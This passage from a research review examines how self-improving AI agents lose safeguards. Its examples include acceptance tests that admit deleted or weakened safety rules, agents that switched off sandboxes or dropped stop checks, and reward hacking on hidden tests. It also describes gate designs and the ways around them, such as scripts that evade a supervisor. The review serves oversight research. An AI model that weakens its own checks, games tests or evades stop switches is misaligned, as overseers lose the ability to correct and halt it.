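| Harm veto | Greedy, and the 40 tasks show no new misuse | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Large harm audit | Greedy, and 120 extra runs show at most 5% misuse and none that is new | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Removal test | Greedy, and misuse stays at or below 5% when any one safeguard is missing | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
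| Significance test | The gain is too large to be likely by chance, at the 5% level | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Random variation explains most of the greedy test's failures. An agent's score varies from run to run, so an unchanged copy can beat the original. If two identical versions tie with probability π, a greedy test accepts the copy with probability (1 − π)/2. In the experiment, edits that did nothing passed about 36% of the time. Masked deletions passed 63% of the time, so they may also have helped slightly on the tasks in the test. They didn't help on new tasks, where the final scaffolds solved 35.8% and the original solved 40.0%.

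The significance test accepted only 4% of all deletions, but it also blocks useful edits. It would pass an edit with a real gain of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, whereas the greedy test would pass it 96% of the time. Even at a 4% acceptance rate, So and colleagues project that the chance of losing protection would rise from under 1% after 8 rounds to 19% after 64 and 77% after 200.

### When a safeguard costs points

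A significance test guards against lucky edits. It doesn't help when removing a safeguard really does raise the score.

A study by So and colleagues tested this in a simulated operations service, where an agent clears out old cache and lock entries and can accidentally delete ones still in use. The most effective rule was to ask an entry's owner before deleting it. When limited to three steps per job, an agent that followed all four rules often ran out of steps and solved 30% of ordinary jobs, compared with 100% without rules. The agent lost protection in 11 of 12 runs under the greedy test and 7 of 12 under the significance test. With a fourth step, the rules barely reduced the share of ordinary jobs solved, and the number of runs that lost protection fell to 5 and 2.

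In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of jobs lost to the ask-the-owner rule by making some owners never reply. With shares of 0%, 3%, 8%, 15% and 32%, protection disappeared under the significance test in 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of the six runs at each level, respectively.

Testing on more jobs made agents more likely to lose their protection. The significance test accepts a deletion if the edited agent solves at least five jobs that the old one failed, and fails none that the old one solved. If the protection makes the agent fail 15% of jobs, a 20-job test contains on average three jobs that only the edited agent can solve, and a 40-job test contains six. All six runs kept their protection with 20 jobs, and all six lost it with 40. Using a simulator, So and colleagues had correctly predicted more losses with more jobs, although they had predicted about two losses with 20 jobs.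 Wei and colleagues' acceptance rule would have the same weakness, because its error term shrinks as the number of jobs grows, which lets smaller gains pass.

In 18 other runs, DeepSeek wrote its own edits and aimed to make the scaffold cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a rule but often weakened one. Ten edits to the safety text passed, and seven of them relaxed a check. On new tasks, the ten edits raised success by an average of 7.5 percentage points. One proposed rewrite limited the account check to cases where the agent was unsure who owned the login. That saves a step, but the check no longer catches mistakes the agent doesn't already suspect.

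### Switching to another model

Losing overlapping safeguards can matter as soon as someone runs the same scaffold with a different model. In one run with the harm veto, three deletions passed the test with no new misuse detected, leaving only the matching rule. With this scaffold, DeepSeek misused a login in 2.5% of tasks and Qwen3-30B in 57.5%.

A safeguard that is redundant for one model may be essential for another. Either the owner labels or the matching rule was enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen relied mainly on the labels. Qwen misused logins in 2 of 200 runs when a scaffold kept the labels and at least one other rule, and in 89 of 200 runs without the labels.

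Qwen solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks in this environment, so few people would choose it for these tasks. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference was much smaller. Among scaffolds that were still safe with DeepSeek, those from the less strict tests led to only 2.5 percentage points more misuse than those from the significance test.

GEPA, an existing tool that improves prompts automatically, caused a similar problem without deleting anything. In three runs scored only on task success, it kept every login rule word for word, but in two of them it turned the notes into instructions to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules. Qwen misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one of these scaffolds and 5 of 40 with the other, but in none of 80 with the original. Because these numbers are small, So and colleagues treat this as a case study.

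### Freezing safeguards and testing without them

So and colleagues also tried resetting the safety text to its previous wording before each test. In four runs where DeepSeek wrote the edits, the rules stayed intact, and the final scaffolds solved more tasks on average than those from any other test used with DeepSeek. But one scaffold gained a tip elsewhere in its prompt that discouraged extra account checks. Freezing the safety text doesn't prevent new text from working against it, and someone has to decide which text to freeze. In the three-step operations service, freezing only the ask-the-owner rule preserved the protection in all six runs and lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points.

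The removal test in the table checks directly for lost overlap by measuring misuse with each safeguard removed in turn. It also kept all six operations runs protected, but it did this by keeping three rules that hindered the task, and success was 35 percentage points lower. Because it checks whether the safeguards still work, small changes in their wording can pass. In all three runs where DeepSeek wrote the edits, it weakened the matching rule and the change passed the test.

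The example agent is a simpler case because it has only one stop check. In a version of the operations service with only one rule against each danger, the service lost protection in all six runs under the greedy test. The large harm audit kept every rule, rejecting all 23 deletions that the greedy test accepted. A thorough enough test of the switch could therefore protect a stop check, as long as the test covered the situations where overseers would use the switch.

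These experiments show how acceptance tests respond to repeated attempts to delete safeguards, but they don't estimate how often real systems lose safeguards. Some safeguards also matter less than they appear to. When the researchers deleted an instruction to get confirmation before changing a customer's order, DeepSeek still asked for confirmation before all 136 changes. The theory is only partly reliable, since 113 of the 177 predictions that So and colleagues registered in advance held.

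### Longer optimisation and stored experience

Other studies examine whether repeated improvement makes agents less trustworthy overall. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study of three leading models in five agent setups, had agents repeatedly improve graphics-processor code and other algorithms. The agents could see their scores on one set of tests but not on a second, more realistic set. In 73.8% of the graphics-processor optimisations and 46.8% of the others, the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

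The study counts all such cases as reward hacking, which can include honest changes that suit only the visible tests, so the figures don't mean that agents cheated three-quarters of the time. The agents were also optimising other programs rather than their own scaffolds. The increase with more steps still matters for self-improvement, because a long search gives an agent more chances to find edits that raise only the visible score. Asking agents to criticise their own work reduced the problem by 17 to 19 percentage points in some graphics-processor experiments, but didn't help consistently on the other tasks and sometimes made it worse.

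*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found the opposite trend. It selected rewritten harnesses by a numerical grade, then measured reward hacking on GPU tasks that played no part in the selection. The rate of reward hacking fell over successive agents, although the grade never measured it. The study doesn't identify which rewrites were responsible. It may have helped that the signal an agent optimises while working was deliberately kept separate from the one used to select agents.

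An agent's safety can also change without any edits to its code. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) kept the model fixed, let agents build up a memory of harmless web and household tasks, and compared how often harmful requests succeeded before and after. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 683 papers, report that harmless experience can reduce safety in both settings. They suggest, as a possible cause, that agents keep whatever worked locally and reuse it where its safety assumptions no longer hold. They don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

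*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports declines in safety from changes to memory, tools and workflows. Even a step that combines several answers to the same request could make unsafe results more common. Simple measures reduced some of the problems. When the researchers told agents to assess outside software before turning it into a tool, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's refusal rate for unsafe projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. Both models still accepted nearly a third of the unsafe projects.

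### How much reading the edits helps

GPT-4 left the sandbox on in more than 99% of its rewrites. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, which ran in sandboxes with time limits, and most of the edits simply improved coding. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they don't rule out the accidental loss of safeguards. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations.

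People can read the edits, which is a stronger reassurance. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the models switched off STOP's sandbox in simple ways that are easy to detect. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records every change, so its developers could trace the perfect hallucination score to the edit that removed the markers.

Reading an edit works less well when it doesn't look like the removal of a safeguard. So and colleagues had a language model check GEPA's 45 rewrites of the login rules. It flagged 17, but the researchers read those and found that only two relaxed a check, while most of the others made the rules stricter. The checker also failed to flag the rewritten notes that led Qwen to misuse logins. The researchers recognised that problem after running the scaffold with a different model, which suggests that reviewers need test results as well as the text.

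Reading helps even less when training changes a model's weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* found that models could become less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful for a reviewer to find.

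## Where to put a gate on scaffold changes

The example agent's parallel rewrite runs several tool calls at once but drops the stop check. Whether anyone has to approve it depends on where the overseers put their authorisation gate. The table compares five places for the gate, each based on a different idea of self-modification.

| Gate on | Self-modification means | Does the parallel rewrite need permission? | Main cost |
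|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to weights | Running on new weights | No | Small, because weights seldom change |
| A list of files | New contents in the agent's own files | Yes, if `agent.py` is on the list | Keeping the list complete |
| Every persistent write | Anything that lasts into later runs | Yes | A request during nearly every task |
| Measured effects | A change in behaviour or in the overseers' power | Yes, if a test flips the switch | Running the tests |
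| The outer loop and evaluator | A change in how the system selects its versions | No | Slower repairs to faulty tests |

### One edit at five gates

A gate on weights would stop the agent from sending its successful runs to a fine-tuning service. If the gate also covered the model name in `agent.py`, it would stop a switch to another model. But it wouldn't cover any other scaffold edit, so the parallel rewrite would take effect without anyone seeing it.

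A gate on listed files is easy to enforce, because a program can refuse the write. Choosing the files is harder. An engineer might move `stop_requested()` into a separate file, `stop.py`, and list only that file. The parallel rewrite would then pass, because it doesn't change `stop.py` and never calls the function. The list has to include the code that calls the safeguard, so harmless improvements to the loop need permission too. The gate also misses the forty-minute script saved in the calendar project.

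A gate on every persistent write catches that script, a copied agent and the time zone note. It also catches the leap-year correction in `dates.py`, which also persists. It misses changes that never reach the disk, such as the functions Gödel Agent replaces in memory.

Even when the gate works, the reviewer has to notice the missing lines. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that one update can alter several parts of a harness, but safety analysis needs to examine each change separately. A reviewer who saw "run tool calls in parallel" and "remove the stop check" as two requests would probably approve the first and refuse the second.

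A gate on measured effects runs the old and new versions on the same requests, with the switch off and on. If a test flips the switch after the first tool call and the new version continues anyway, the gate holds the edit. This is the only one of the five gates that directly checks preservation, meaning that people can still correct the agent after the edit. It applies equally to an edited loop, a new tool or a successor.

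But tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. Suppose the rewritten scaffold keeps its stop check but runs it only between batches of five tool calls. It would pass a test designed for the old loop, yet an overseer who tried to stop the agent during a batch would have to wait for all five calls to finish. Tests can also miss the loss of overlapping safeguards, which agents could lose one at a time with no visible rise in harm, according to So and colleagues.

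A gate on the outer loop and evaluator stops an agent from rewriting its grader or changing which versions survive. The parallel rewrite does neither, so it passes the gate. The gate still protects any test that flips the switch. Without that protection, an agent could weaken the test first and drop the stop check later.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) combines two of these positions in a system that changes weights, harness and task solutions together. The system can edit only listed harness components, and it can change its local evaluator only when that evaluator disagrees with the real-world one. The paper acknowledges that such rules can reject useful changes.

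### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate on measured effects. Their agent can't rewrite its code, but it can write rules for itself that later sessions may load. The system works in four stages:

1. Detect. An evaluator scores each turn from 0 to 1. The system reacts if ten turns pass without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score is still below 0.5, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. Further metrics must confirm that something went wrong before the session counts as evidence.
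2. Notice. The system records the problem in a workspace outside the conversation.
3. Heal. The agent reads the notice, inspects the failure and writes a rule meant to prevent it.
4. Validate. The system tests the rule and decides whether to keep it.

The preferred test replays up to three failed sessions and up to two "protected" sessions, in which the agent did something well. The rule must raise its target metric by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and no metric in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more. The system would therefore reject a rule that raises task completion from 0.4 to 0.7 in a failed session but lowers tool-call accuracy from 0.9 to 0.8 in a protected one.

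The agent has no tool that can edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored sessions or the record of accepted rules. However, a new rule is already in force during its trial, so the gate controls only whether the rule is kept. That may be acceptable for advice about tool calls, but an edit that removed a stop check would have to be tested in a sandbox, because the overseers' stop switch wouldn't work during the trial.

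In 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system kept 1,244. Replay rejected 383, including 211 that helped with the failure they were written for but damaged something that previously worked. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. This is good evidence that agents often propose repairs with side effects, and the true number of such repairs may be higher because each test covered at most two protected sessions.

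The system decided only about a third of the cases by replay, though. It sent the rest to a weaker trial, which checks whether the failure happens less often in the next three sessions and includes no protected sessions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay wasn't possible, the system rejected no rules.

Average task completion was higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were statistically significant. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test a version that keeps every rule, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the gate. Rules that each passed the gate could also do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on a set of app-based tasks, the harness's advantage fell from +0.017 to −0.016 as the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Runs cost 1.72 times as much overall and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

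These experiments measured only task performance, but Tayebati and colleagues note that the same test could use safety or permission signals. For the example agent, one protected session could be a run in which the overseer flips the switch and the agent stops.

### Anytime-valid tests and the error budget

Replaying five sessions leaves a lot to chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses an anytime-valid test to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its prompt. With this kind of statistical test, someone can check the result after every task and stop once the evidence is strong enough, while still controlling the error rate.

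The test works like a series of bets and starts with a stake of 1. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. On each remaining task, it bets half its stake on the new version. The stake grows by half if the new version was the one that succeeded and shrinks by half if the old one was:

stake × 1.5 after a win, stake × 0.5 after a loss

If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so by Ville's inequality the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore accepts an edit when the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, but an edit with one loss needs ten wins.

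ZayxShawn compared the betting test with a simple rule that kept any edit that raised the score on 40 practice problems. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these didn't help on fresh problems. The betting test accepted almost none. The experiments used only prompt edits and small models of up to 3 billion parameters, so they are clear evidence of the statistical problem but weaker evidence about large coding agents.

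The 5% limit applies to each edit separately. If an agent tested 80 useless edits and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be about 98%. Wu and colleagues instead divide one error budget among all the tests. One of their schedules allows test i an error rate of

0.05 / (i(i + 1))

The shares never add up to more than 0.05, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and the terms cancel when added. The chance of ever accepting a useless edit therefore stays below 5%, however many tests there are. But the shares shrink quickly. With the same bets of half the stake, the requirements become:

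| Test | Share of the error budget | Stake needed | Wins needed, with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 80th | 0.000008 | 129,600 | 30 |

Failed tests also use up their share of the budget, so an agent that proposes many bad edits makes it harder for a later good one to pass. The count also has to persist across restarts, or an agent could get a fresh budget by crashing. Someone who knows there will be exactly 80 tests can give each an equal share of 0.000625, which means each edit needs 19 straight wins to pass.

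Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept a small real gain, averaging 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, when a test can use at most 512 observations. It would accept the gain 29% of the time with the full 5% allowance, but under 5% of the time with the tenth share. No test could accept it more than about 15% of the time with that share.

In one simulation, keeping every edit that looked better in a quick check led to at least one useless edit in 76.5% of runs. The budgeted test accepted no useless edits in 2,000 runs but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A flat 5% test for every edit also accepted none and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the budgeted test, so the simulation supports careful testing more than the shrinking budget.

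The time and resources such gates need limit their use in practice. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a gate for edits to the harness around a frozen model, with a ledger of every decision and the budget it used. Sengupta left the gate out of the live software-engineering runs because it took too long. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a performance ceiling for reliable self-improvement from the resources that verification and evaluation require.

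Even with a bigger budget, these tests wouldn't be authorisation gates, because they measure how well a change performs, not whether anyone has approved it. The parallel rewrite could win thirty tasks in a row without anyone flipping the switch. Chen and colleagues' model of a self-evolving agent separates the two, with one variable for an update's estimated usefulness and another for the safety and authorisation evidence it needs.

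Wu and colleagues limit their certificates in a similar way. They put the evaluator, test data, certificate code and budget records in a protected layer that the agent's edits can't rewrite. A certificate earned under the old rules doesn't authorise changing those rules. A statistical gate on scaffold edits therefore needs a separate gate on changes to the outer loop and evaluator.

### Ouroboros and its reviewed commits

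*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its prompts, tools and core code while people use it. It keeps them in a Git repository, which records every version. The owner chooses one of three modes. The first blocks the agent from editing its repository, the second allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the third allows edits to those files after review.

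Each proposed commit, or saved change, goes through these steps:

1. Automatic checks look at the version, the size of the change and the handling of private data.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the exact change.
3. A panel of language models reviews the change against the agent's written constitution. If too few reviewers respond, the change can't get a clean pass.
4. The system computes the fingerprint again and cancels the commit if anything has changed since the review.

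The second fingerprint prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless version and then saving a different one. In another setting that the owner controls, an additional model reviews how the change fits with the whole repository. If a change goes wrong, the system can restore an earlier reviewed version without a new review, so the gate doesn't delay emergency repairs.

Some controls lie outside the repository. A separate supervisor program starts the agent and handles the operator's `/panic` command before the agent sees it. The command ends all of the agent's processes. The agent also can't raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools.

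Razzhigaev and colleagues also restrict the choice of model. Switching to another provider could make the agent more capable, less likely to refuse requests or much more expensive, without changing the interface users see. The system therefore treats a switch as an audited configuration change, and instructions about which model to use come through the operator's private channel. A gate like this would have applied when Gödel Agent began sending requests to GPT-4o.

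The longest-running public copy, named Hope, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026 and made 1,085 commits to itself. After people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. The review system handled 1,522 attempts over the whole period and blocked 63.5% of recent ones. The block rate alone doesn't show how many of the blocked edits were harmful or how many harmful ones got through.

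The reviewers may share the agent's blind spots, as Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent submitted the parallel rewrite, the panel might miss the absent stop check just as the agent did. `/panic` would still work, because it doesn't depend on the agent's loop. No recorded episode shows the agent resisting the operator's shutdown. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one deployment, described by its own developers, and ordinary use is a weaker test than a deliberate attempt to break the controls.

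### A part that the agent cannot modify

Zhang and colleagues briefly suggest something similar in their discussion of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They consider giving a self-improving agent safety principles from the start, but say it would be hard to make the system keep them. One option they think worth exploring is an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, though they didn't build one.

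Such a part would need to control the agent's processes from outside so it could halt the agent, as Ouroboros's supervisor does. To evaluate the agent, it would also need tests and data that the agent can't change, as in the Self-Healing Harness. Neither system fully combines both abilities. The Self-Healing Harness determines which rules last but has no emergency stop, while Ouroboros keeps much of its review logic in the repository that the agent edits. Depending on the owner's settings, the agent could therefore propose changes to the code that reviews its later changes.

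"Unmodifiable" should mean that the agent can't change the evaluating part, but people can. If nobody could change it, it would gradually fall behind the agent it was supposed to check. For example, the parallel rewrite creates situations that the old tests don't cover, so people would have to add a test that flips the switch while several commands are running.

Xu's agents edit the harness they run on, but Xu put all the safeguards, including the fixed execution interface and a scan for reward hacking, in parts the agents can't modify. Xu recommends doing the same in deployment and reviewing the evolved code before anyone uses it.

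For the example agent, this would mean moving the stop switch out of `agent.py` and into a small supervisor program that starts the agent and can kill it. The parallel rewrite could then drop the old check without disabling the switch. Unlike a check between tool calls, though, a sudden kill might leave a half-written file. It also stops only processes the supervisor controls, so a job the agent had already started on another company's servers could keep running.

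### How much people can review

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 edits in two weeks come to roughly six a day. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, one engineer could review them all in about two hours a day. Hope's 1,522 attempts come to between nine and ten a day, which would take just over three hours to review.

Agents that write rules during their tasks can propose a large number of changes. The Self-Healing Harness experiments produced 2,306 proposals, an average of 144 per run. Even at five minutes each, reading them would take 12 hours per run, and the reviewer would have to answer quickly to avoid holding up the task. People facing that many requests may start approving them without reading them.

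Reviewers can save effort by checking an agent only when somebody wants to use it outside the search. For the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, a reviewer could read the six edits in its line of descent and ignore the other branches. This works only if the unreviewed agents stay in a sandbox during the search and somebody compares the final code with the original, in case several small edits together removed a safeguard.

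Claude Code, a commercial product, handles the same trade-off with permission modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode requires a prompt for everything except reading. Another mode also allows ordinary file edits without a prompt, but not writes to protected paths such as `.claude`, the folder that holds a project's settings for the agent. A third mode bypasses permissions, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

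The agent can't easily give itself more freedom by editing the project's settings files. Claude Code ignores those files if they turn on bypass mode or auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode doesn't work either.

In recent versions, Anthropic has made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions. Anthropic cites less "prompt fatigue" as one advantage, but warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. A model can review many more requests than a person can, but overseers then need a way to check the reviewing model, for example by occasionally submitting an edit that they know it should refuse.

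### The objection that broad gates stop ordinary tool-writing

A coding agent's job is to write code that lasts, so a gate on every persistent write would interrupt almost everything useful it does, including correcting `dates.py`, saving a test script and recording the time zone setting. A narrower gate on the agent's own files avoids this but misses tools and successors that have the same effect as editing its loop. The objection is that overseers must choose between a gate too broad to be practical and one the agent can easily bypass by accident.

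It is a strong argument against making the gate depend on who owns a file, but it is weaker if the safeguard sits outside everything the agent can write to. If a supervisor can kill all of the agent's processes, scripts like the forty-minute one don't need approval to keep the stop switch working, because an overseer can end them at any time.

Overseers can also separate writing something from putting it into use. Ouroboros lets its subagents edit separate copies of a project but not commit changes to the live system. The example agent could draft tools in a temporary folder and ask permission only when it wants every later run to load one. Notes such as the time zone setting could take effect at once and be logged, while instructions to skip tests or ignore a stop request would need permission first. A person or model would still have to tell the two kinds of note apart, and a model would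 sometimes get it wrong.

A little evidence suggests that review needn't make an agent uncompetitive. On 655 software tasks with the same model, a frozen copy of Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex solved 59.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But nobody has compared Ouroboros with a version that evolved without review, so its gate may have kept it from improving more.

A script can still evade the supervisor by starting work elsewhere, such as by calling another provider's model or renting a server. Reviewing each script for this would bring back most of the interruptions. It is simpler to withhold the passwords and network access such a script would need, and make the agent ask for them.
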